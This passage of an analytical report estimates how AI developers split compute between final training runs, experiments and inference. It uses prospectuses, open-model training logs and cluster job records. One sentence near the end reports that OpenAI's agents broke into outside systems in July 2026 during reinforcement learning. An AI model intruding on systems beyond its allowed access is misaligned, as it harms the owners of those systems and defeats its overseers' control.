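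These percentages must be adjusted before they can be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies account for sales through cloud partners differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic also pays for the compute used to serve these sales, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly 10% of the company's compute in 2025. If that inference were excluded, as it is from OpenAI's accounts, development would have been about 67% of Anthropic's spending.

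The adjustment has probably grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that cloud partners brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that by late 2026, more than 40% of the company's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, showed compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic added unaudited results for the third quarter, when the expense was $9.863 billion. The table combines figures from EconoTimes, Sacra and Tully, and the compute figures for the fourth quarter of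 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from them.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 3.0 | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

The expense covers all compute, and neither EconoTimes nor Sacra reports how much went to development and how much to serving customers. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute expense does not establish a gross margin, because the expense includes more than serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic also does not report how many tokens (the small pieces of text its models process) it handled for customers, what each one cost, or how much of its contracted capacity was in use, all of which would help with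 an estimate.

The accounts put an upper limit on the cost of inference. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took 60 cents of every dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, Anthropic's inference would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the company spent on all compute that quarter. The cost of serving customers must therefore have fallen considerably as a share of revenue.

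How much cheaper determines the split. If the margin is the percentage of revenue left after paying for customer inference, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion and compute expense of $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 give these possibilities:

| Margin | Customer inference | Share of compute expense |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $16.6 billion | 88% |
| 60% | $13.3 billion | 71% |
| 70% | $10.0 billion | 53% |
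| 80% | $6.6 billion | 35% |
| 85% | $5.0 billion | 27% |

At a margin of about 77%, inference would have kept the 40% share it had in 2025, and a higher margin would mean a smaller share. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* connects a margin of 85% with the prospectus. If that margin was calculated in the same way as those in the table, development took nearly three quarters of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026. But companies calculate margins in several ways, and one that left out the costs of serving free users, for example, would understate inference's share.

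According to the amended prospectus quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, at a cost "significantly" above that of comparable long-term capacity. That was half of the quarter's compute expense. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the $5 billion bought as much as $3.3 billion would have under long-term contracts. Higher prices may therefore explain some of the 77% increase in spending since the second quarter. If Anthropic rented these chips mainly to keep up with customer demand, inference's share of spending was higher than its share of chip-hours.

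Price cuts can also lower Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, even if the company divides its chips exactly as before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

Later accounts will be harder to compare with these. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available, even if some went unused. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it is increasingly leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip company. Anthropic will spread the cost of that equipment over time, much as it would if it owned the equipment.

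### SpaceX's AI segment

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and now calls it SpaceXAI. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus comes closer than Anthropic's figures to showing how compute is divided by use. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the AI segment's spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion for research and development and by $412 million for cost of revenue. Research and development accounted for 78% of the combined increase.

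That percentage excludes the cost of the chips. SpaceX owns most of the chips SpaceXAI uses and spreads their cost over several years as depreciation, which rose by another $1.673 billion. The accounts don't divide this depreciation by use, so research and development's share of the combined increase could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the added depreciation was for research, to 88%, if all of it was.

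The segment also includes X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Epoch AI presumes that most of the segment's $1.7 billion cost of revenue in 2024 came from running X, so treating that figure as spending on AI inference would be badly misleading. The increases in 2025 may also include some of X's costs.

Depreciation also means that SpaceX's expenses lag behind its compute. It spent $6 billion in 2024 on Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Spread over six years, that is $1 billion a year, but Epoch AI estimates that only about $300 million appeared as research expense in 2024 because the site opened in September. A lab that rented the same chips would have recorded the cost as it used them.

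The segment became even harder to interpret in 2026. SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic in May for $1.25 billion a month, and it agreed to rent 110,000 processors to Google from October. Those chips are for other companies' models, so SpaceX's total spending on AI data centres no longer measures what its own lab uses.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. This expense was $16.76 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. It includes salaries and compute, along with some legal, personnel and charitable costs. Alphabet counts inference for Google's products elsewhere in its accounts.

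Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. The cloud business rents chips to other companies and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business clients. The other half includes both DeepMind's research and Gemini's answers in Google Search, so the split doesn't separate research from serving customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of Alphabet's total. Epoch also treats Alphabet's research spending as weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for development work at the end of 2025, but this figure depends on guesses about how much of the spending went to salaries and what Google's own chips cost it.

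Even the amount of compute that Meta's AI lab receives is unclear. Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements, and in early 2025 it expected most of that year's capital spending to go to this core business. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs receives 33% to 80% of the company's working AI compute, but has no figure for how the lab divides its share. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s but counts as research because Meta never released the model.

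### How much capacity each lab had

Epoch AI's estimates of chip capacity cover all five labs. The table gives its median estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals for 2025.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7 times |
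| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 3.1 times |

OpenAI's figures are among the most reliable because the company disclosed that its chips used 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of processors that Nvidia was selling. Its second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, was similar for 2025 (1.64 million chips) but higher for 2024 (506,000). This supports the suspicion that the power-based estimate for 2024 is too low for OpenAI's reported spending that year.

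The 2025 figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute during the year. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations, including that Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them because many were Amazon's and Google's own designs.

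Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was around 870,000 H100-equivalents. If GPT-4.5's training run took 185 million chip-hours, the midpoint estimate, that half could have repeated it in about nine days, assuming one job could use all the chips efficiently.

### Why GPT-5 took less training but more research

OpenAI's research and development expenses more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to changes in post-training.

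Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, then made additional post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which lowers the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers from limited data, and the saving depends on which tasks the developer measures.

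Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, which could in principle have produced a stronger model. Each rollout in reinforcement learning takes more compute on a larger model, and so does each test of a new method. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks for the model to practise on. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, so waiting would have hurt OpenAI's business. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one.

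The same change therefore made a good model cheaper to train once OpenAI knew how, but it raised research spending because finding out how took many experiments. The cost of a final run depends on the method a lab has settled on, while the research budget can grow as fast as the lab can obtain chips and think of things to test.

Epoch AI also asked whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated data for it. It expected the decline in training compute to be temporary. If post-training kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would soon use about as much compute as pre-training, and any further growth would then make the whole run larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

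### Is inference taking a larger share?

Inference probably took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, but the size of the increase depends on the source. Epoch AI's figures imply a rise from 26% to about half. If OpenAI instead spent the leaked figure of $3.77 billion on inference in 2024, and $5 billion on development, the 2024 share was 43% and the rise was much smaller. In the audited accounts, cost of revenue rose from 25% to 28% of the combined total of cost of revenue and research and development. These amounts also include salaries and other costs, and cost of revenue would exclude any inference that OpenAI booked as research.

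Anthropic's revenue was 13 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier, while its compute expense was 4.3 times as high. These figures don't show that customers now take most of its compute, or even whether inference's share rose or fell, because the margin on inference could have risen enough for that share to fall. No usable series exists for SpaceX, Google DeepMind or Meta.

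### Final runs inside development

Accounts are least informative about final training runs. When a lab rents chips to train a model, it generally records the cost as research and development, whether or not it later releases the model. The accounts therefore combine successful runs, failed runs and small experiments in one line, and a stricter audit would not separate them.

The totals can still show how much final runs would have to cost to make up most of development compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's development compute in 2025 at about $8 billion. A run like GPT-4.5's, at the midpoint estimate of $390 million, would be about 5% of that, so OpenAI would have needed about ten of them to reach half. This seems unlikely, because its flagship model that year took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI also released other models in 2025 and may have been training some of its 2026 models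 by the end of the year. Its accounts don't show what any of these cost. Measuring final runs' share of compute directly would require records of individual runs.

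## Smaller and open developers: filings, training logs and cluster records

No frontier lab has published a full record of its training runs, but some smaller developers have come close. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending on development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Several developers of open models have published the chip-hours they used, and two large organisations have released statistics on the jobs that ran on their research clusters. In these sources, final training runs take from about 12% to about two thirds of development compute. Much of the difference comes from what each developer counted.

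### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu used the two listings to check whether OpenAI's share of about 10% for final runs in 2024 was unusual. MiniMax spent $141 million on development compute from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. To find out how much of this went to final runs, they estimated the training cost of the models each company had released.

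The MiniMax and Z.ai estimates, like the OpenAI one, match each spending period to models released one quarter later. MiniMax's spending is matched to its releases in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's to its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. The one-quarter lag is a guess, and GPT-4.5 apparently came out about five months after its training ended. A longer lag would match the same spending to later models, which probably cost more at a fast-growing company, and so would raise the final runs' share.

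Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the formula that links FLOP, utilisation and price. Because the inputs are uncertain, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to see how much the answer varies. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew random values for utilisation, the price per chip-hour, and the FLOP count of any model whose developer had disclosed too little to determine it. Within a round, they gave every model the same price and the same utilisation for a given kind of training, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the range of results, because if each model had its own random price, high and low values would partly cancel out in the total.

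In the simulation, final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of development compute for MiniMax (about $32 million) and 12.3% for Z.ai (about $27 million). Z.ai's true share may be lower, because the $216 million counted as its development compute spending covers only fees to outside suppliers, not the cost of equipment it owns.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one poorly documented model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that its training cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training total, although $18 million is 56% of the $32 million total. Medians of skewed distributions don't generally sum to the median of the total, which may explain some of the mismatch. Denain and Wu consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo earned 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on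 training the models that matter most to their business, but this is a weak check on a range that spans a factor of ten.

Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Adding Hailuo 02 back raises it to about 16% at the low end of the model's cost range and 48% at the high end. The 12.2% figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models because the denominator still includes research on Hailuo. If Hailuo's share of development compute matched its 32.7% share of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

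Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty because the article gives two utilisation ranges for it, and the published shares could be based on either. The range in the main text has a midpoint of 10% and the one in the appendix about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs roughly three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of Z.ai's final-run costs at the higher utilisation, switching to the lower one would raise Z.ai's share from 12% to 18%.

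The denominators are also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI table, which cites page numbers in the listing documents, gives MiniMax's development compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. That is more than the $141 million Denain and Wu give for the full year ending on the same date, so either one figure is wrong or the two count different costs. If MiniMax spent at the nine-month rate for the whole year, its total was about $189 million, and final runs were 17% of it. Z.ai's figures are consistent only if its spending jumped from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the first half of 2025.

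The Epoch AI table also gives spending on customer inference, which was $38 million at MiniMax in those nine months and $9 million at Z.ai in the first half of 2025. Development therefore took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's, compared with probably half to three quarters of OpenAI's in 2025. Both companies had little customer business in these periods, with revenue of $53 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai.

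### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu also used the shares to explore the idea that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments than the leaders, so final runs should take a larger share of its development compute. Such a company can learn from published papers and rumours, train on the output of leading models, or study how those models behave. Even knowing that something is possible helps its researchers decide where to look. If this is right, a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost.

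MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. So does Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models to use as training data. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that three data points with wide margins of error are not strong evidence either way.

The evidence for the hypothesis may be even weaker than that. MiniMax's higher share depends on Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo models it would be almost the same as Z.ai's. OpenAI's share could plausibly be as high as 25%, which would reverse the comparison.

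The share of compute going to final training runs is also a poor test of whether followers save on experiments by learning from rivals. It rises when a company releases more of the models it trains, whether or not it learned anything from its rivals. A follower that saves money on some experiments may also spend the savings on others. A better test would compare how much each company spent on experiments to reach the same level of performance. Followers do have less to spend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

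### SmolLM3

Researchers can count experiments directly from open developers' logs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which develops and hosts open models, built SmolLM3. The model has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is small enough to run on a phone. Hugging Face trained it on 11 trillion tokens and reported the compute as follows.

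| Work | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Ablations for pre-training | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Ablations for mid-training | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | 437,760 | 100% |

Mid-training is a later stage in which the model learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. Experiments and debugging together took 58% as many GPU-hours as the main run, or 37% of the total. The text gives 20 days for pre-training ablations, but the figure in the table corresponds to 15. Using 20 days would raise the share for experiments and debugging to 40%.

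Hugging Face restarted the main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at full scale. A trillion tokens would take just under three days at the main run's eventual pace. The restart and debugging line includes three days on all 384 GPUs, so it probably covers the abandoned attempt.

Most of the experiments were small. To test changes to the model's design, the team trained a model with about 1.2 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so each test needed less than 0.2% of the main run's FLOP. The team could therefore run more than 100 ablations.

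The main run's 63% share would be lower if the total included post-training experiments, which Hugging Face left out. The total also excludes work that the team inherited. The team already had a working method from its previous model, SmolLM2, and started from the design of Meta's Llama models. Hugging Face recommends starting from a proven design because it contains the results of thousands of experiments by other people. SmolLM3 illustrates the catch-up hypothesis better than MiniMax does because Hugging Face identifies what the team borrowed.

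### OLMo and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, has published two accounts of the compute used for its open language models, and the two give very different results.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the institute's earlier OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The institute's 813 development runs took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. Development runs with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the sizes of the largest final models, accounted for about 70% of development's environmental impact.

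Development's share was smaller when measured by electricity. It used 459 megawatt-hours, a third of the total, and the final runs used 913. But the final runs in this count include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Those models used 84 megawatt-hours, and counting them as development raises its share to 40%.

Denain and Wu gave no numbers for the claim that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, but the figures from Morrison and colleagues for hours and electricity bear on it. According to those figures, each GPU used about 28% less electricity per hour in development than in final training. Electricity is only a rough proxy for arithmetic, but GPUs draw less power when they are waiting for data.

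Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Final runs took only 1.49 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 17.8%. The paper also breaks the total down by stage:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1,285,000 | 31.5% |
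| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning on preferences between answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1,485,000 | 17.8% |

Pre-training has the highest share because its final runs are so large. In mid-training, the institute tried many data mixtures before a comparatively short final run, so experiments used almost 40 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

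*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* states that development's share of total compute rose from about 50% in the earlier project to 82.2%. This misstates the earlier finding that development had about half as much impact as training, or a third of the combined total. In GPU-hours, development's share doubled from 41% to 82%, a larger increase than the paper reports.

The paper attributes the increase to a more complicated process, in which each added stage needs its own experiments. Its figures only partly support this, because most of the increase came from far more experimentation on stages that already existed. Pre-training and mid-training, which the institute also explored for the earlier models, took 6.56 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, 79% of them for development. Development's share would therefore have nearly doubled even if post-training had used no compute.

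These totals leave out 4.9 million GPU-hours that the institute used to generate and filter training data on the Frontier supercomputer. Frontier's AMD chips are slower, so adding the hours together would be misleading, but electricity use can be compared. Final runs used about 19% of the electricity excluding data generation and about 16% including it.

Olmo 3 also provides measurements of reinforcement learning, for which the utilisation assumed by Denain and Wu is very uncertain. The final run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 68,500 GPU-hours to produce rollouts and 27,400 to learn from them. The GPUs used for learning were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts to finish. Morrison and colleagues don't report utilisation in FLOP, so these figures can't show which of the two ranges is right, but they support the view that reinforcement learning uses chips much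 less fully than pre-training.

Olmo 3's share of 17.8% falls between those of OpenAI and MiniMax, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* presents this as independent support for Denain and Wu. The support is useful because the Olmo 3 figure comes from logs rather than financial accounts. But the shares for SmolLM3 and the earlier OLMo models are far outside that range, so the agreement does not establish a typical share for all developers.

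The Allen Institute's compute split also fits poorly with the catch-up hypothesis. The institute was well behind the frontier, could read the same papers as everyone else, and had its own earlier models to build on, yet it used more than four fifths of its GPU-hours on development. Learning from others may reduce the number of experiments a developer needs, but the number it runs also depends on how much it wants to improve on what it learned, and running experiments is part of a research institute's purpose.

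### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

Some developers publish only the cost of the final run. The best-known is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose V3 model performed comparably to the then-leading closed models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the model's full training. Pre-training took 2.664 million of these hours, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

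The report states that these costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", but it describes some of that work. DeepSeek had tested two main parts of the design in its previous model, V2. It also ran ablations on how the model predicts tokens, how it distributes work among its components, and whether 8-bit training harms the results. V3 learned to reason partly from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model. The 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training would occupy DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs for about two and a half hours, so they can't plausibly include the training of R1.

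The $5.6 million is therefore an estimate for V3's final run alone, and the total needed to calculate that run's share of development compute is missing. If the share was the same as for SmolLM3's main run, developing V3 would have cost about $9 million in compute. With Olmo 3's share, it would have cost about $31 million. Neither developer is a good model for DeepSeek, but the range shows how uncertain the full cost remains. The published figure is also not comparable to another lab's entire research budget.

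Even a figure for the main run can be incomplete. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model trained at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, gives about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run of the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. This figure is too low, according to the developers, because it omits failures, downtime and early performance problems. They estimate that with a working system, the same training would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, or almost 50% more.

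### Jobs on shared clusters

Records from shared clusters cover every job that researchers submit, including failed jobs and work that never appears in a paper. The two best public examples are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most of the growth in reinforcement learning and come from clusters that used A100s.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Seren and Kalos, from March to August 2023. The laboratory used their 4,704 GPUs to develop language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. It served its finished models from a different cluster, so the figures exclude customer inference. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours over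 11 months on two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, which had about 24,000 GPUs in total.

| Cluster | Kind of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Meta's clusters | Smaller than one 8-GPU server | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| Meta's clusters | About 4,000 GPUs | Under 1% | 12% |
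| RSC-1 | 256 GPUs or more | Not given | Over 66% |
| RSC-2 | 256 GPUs or more | Not given | Over 52% |

At both organisations, a few large jobs used most of the compute, although most jobs were small. In Kalos, jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 96% of GPU time.

If the two Shanghai clusters were equally busy, pre-training took about 82% of their combined GPU time. This could still be consistent with the finding that final runs are a minority of development compute, because Hu and colleagues sorted jobs by type, using details such as job names, and not every pre-training job is part of a final run. Some could be scaling experiments, tests of new software, or training runs for large models that the laboratory later abandoned.

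The paper's account of failures suggests that the pre-training category included both research and final runs. It covers logs from 647 pre-training tasks in Kalos and 675 in Seren, far more than the number of models any laboratory would release in six months. Many of these tasks were probably restarts of the same run, since hardware faults often interrupted training, so the count doesn't show how many separate models there were. But the paper describes a 104-billion-parameter model as an early attempt, made while the training software was still in development. A month later, the laboratory was training a 123-billion-parameter model with improved software. If the laboratory never released the 104-billion-parameter model, all of the pre-training for it was research.

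Completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources, but the rest was not necessarily wasted. When a job crashes after saving its progress, the next job can resume with most of its work intact, so a successful final run may consist almost entirely of jobs that failed.

Olmo 3 shows that pre-training can take a large share of compute even when final runs take a small one. Pre-training and mid-training took 79% of its GPU-hours, close to the estimate for Shanghai, but the final runs of those two stages took only 16%. The Shanghai laboratory's true share for final runs could be much higher or lower. Its records are compatible with Denain and Wu's estimates but don't confirm them.

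Meta's records don't show which jobs were final runs either, because Kokolis and colleagues sorted jobs by size. Jobs with 256 or more GPUs took most of the GPU time, even though these were general research clusters and Meta trained its more recent Llama models elsewhere. Contrary to a common view, then, small experiments did not take up most of the research compute on these clusters. A large job may therefore be an experiment, which matters for any limit on the size of individual runs.

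### The ratios compared

The table lists each ratio and what it measures. Dollar amounts for final runs are calculated from the published percentages. The cluster rows give the share of a type of job, which may include both final runs and research.

| Developer or cluster | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Final runs of models released in 2025 (32 million) | Development compute, October 2024 to September 2025 (141 million) | Dollars | 22.6% |
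| MiniMax without Hailuo | Final runs of its other models (17 million) | The same 141 million, including research on Hailuo | Dollars | 12.2% |
| Z.ai | Final runs of models released October 2024 to September 2025 (27 million) | Fees for development compute, July 2024 to June 2025 (216 million) | Dollars | 12.3% |
| SmolLM3 | Main pre-training run (276,480) | Main run, ablations and debugging, without post-training (437,760) | GPU-hours | 63% |
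| Earlier OLMo models | Final runs, including some unreleased models (970,000) | Final and development runs (1.65 million) | GPU-hours | 59% |
| Earlier OLMo models | Final runs, including some unreleased models (913) | Final and development runs (1,372) | Megawatt-hours | 67% |
| Earlier OLMo models | Final runs of released models only (829) | Final and development runs (1,372) | Megawatt-hours | 60% |
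| Olmo 3 | Final runs, including post-training (1.49 million) | Final and development runs, without data generation (8.34 million) | GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Olmo 3 | Final runs, including post-training | Final runs, development and data generation | Electricity | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Final run (2.788 million) | Not published | GPU-hours | Unknown |
| Apertus 70B | Main run, without overheads (about 6 million) | Not published | GPU-hours | Unknown |
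| Kalos | Pre-training jobs | All GPU jobs | GPU-hours | 94.0% |
| Seren | Pre-training jobs | All GPU jobs | GPU-hours | 69.5% |
| RSC-1 | Jobs with 256 or more GPUs | All jobs | GPU-hours | Over 66% |
| RSC-2 | Jobs with 256 or more GPUs | All jobs | GPU-hours | Over 52% |

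## Inference inside the labs

Labs run their own models on a large scale, and many people claim that this internal inference already uses more compute than final training runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that leading companies would shift compute from pre-training and outside customers to post-training, synthetic data and internal deployment.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs and about $4.5 billion on other development compute. If internal inference made up a little over a tenth of that $4.5 billion, it exceeded final training.

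A direct test needs either a lab's chip-hours sorted by purpose or the number of tokens it generates for itself and their cost. Chip counts don't help because labs move chips between uses. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript with a summary, Anthropic values being able to use the same compute for developing models, speeding up its own products and serving customers.

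The closest thing to an accounting test is a comparison of OpenAI's leaked inference spending for 2024 with its cost of revenue. Inference spending was $1.12 billion higher, and that excess is more than twice the cost of the year's final training runs. If half of the excess was for internal inference, OpenAI spent more on internal inference than on final runs that year. But free users' requests could account for all of the excess, depending on where OpenAI recorded their cost.

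### Four uses

Internal inference includes several activities that belong in different parts of a lab's budget. The table sorts them by purpose, as the rest of this report does. The last column is less certain because companies have some freedom in how they record costs.

| Use | Final run | Research compute | Cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts for reinforcement learning | If the run produces a released model | If the run is an experiment or the lab shelves the model | Unlikely |
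| Generating training data | No, by convention | Yes | Unlikely |
| Evaluation | If it happens within the final run | If it is a separate test | Possible for checks on a live product |
| Agents working for staff | No | If they help to build models | Possible if they answer customers' support requests, or if the lab doesn't separate staff use from customer use |

Rollouts can take most of the compute in reinforcement learning. In the final run for Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, they used 71% of the GPU-hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives one example of how a frontier lab divides reinforcement learning compute among models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation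 to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models started with about three times as many GPUs as the Astra class.

That ratio is unusual because OpenAI had already limited reinforcement learning after its agents broke into outside systems in July. Most of the Astra-class runs in the weeks before 7 August were tests of new safety and security measures. Many of the rollouts that summer therefore used research compute, but the percentages don't measure how many chip-hours they took.

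Generating training data can also use about as much compute as final training. The final runs account for about 19% of Olmo 3's electricity if data generation and filtering are excluded, and about 16% if they are included. This implies that generating and filtering the data used about as much electricity as all the final runs combined, though because the percentages are rounded, it could be anywhere from two thirds to one and a third times as much.

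A rough calculation for Olmo 3 shows that internal inference can match final training, even without counting the staff's own use of AI. If rollouts took 71% of reinforcement learning in its experiments too, they used about 925,000 GPU-hours outside the final runs, or 62% as many as the final runs used. Even if only half of the data work was inference, the two uses together come to about 1.1 times the final runs. However, this calculation mixes GPU-hours with electricity, and the Allen Institute runs an unusually large number of experiments for each model it releases.

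Evaluation looks much smaller in the logs from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Kalos cluster and Kyutai's Moshi, where it took well under a tenth of chip time. But neither developer was testing agents that work for hours or days and produce far more text than a model answering an exam question. OpenAI's attempt to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, began as an evaluation of a new model, and its agents generated hundreds of billions of tokens in a few days.

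### What OpenAI's researchers use

The best evidence on staff use comes from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's own records of Codex, its tool for coding and other work. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. These counts cover both Codex and ChatGPT, so staff moving from one to the other can't explain the growth. Johnston and colleagues caution that OpenAI's workers aren't representative of those at other companies, partly because OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use the tools.

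OpenAI later reported that, by mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what outside developers pay. The 90th percentile was more than $7,000 a day. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reports that the median had been $14 in late March.

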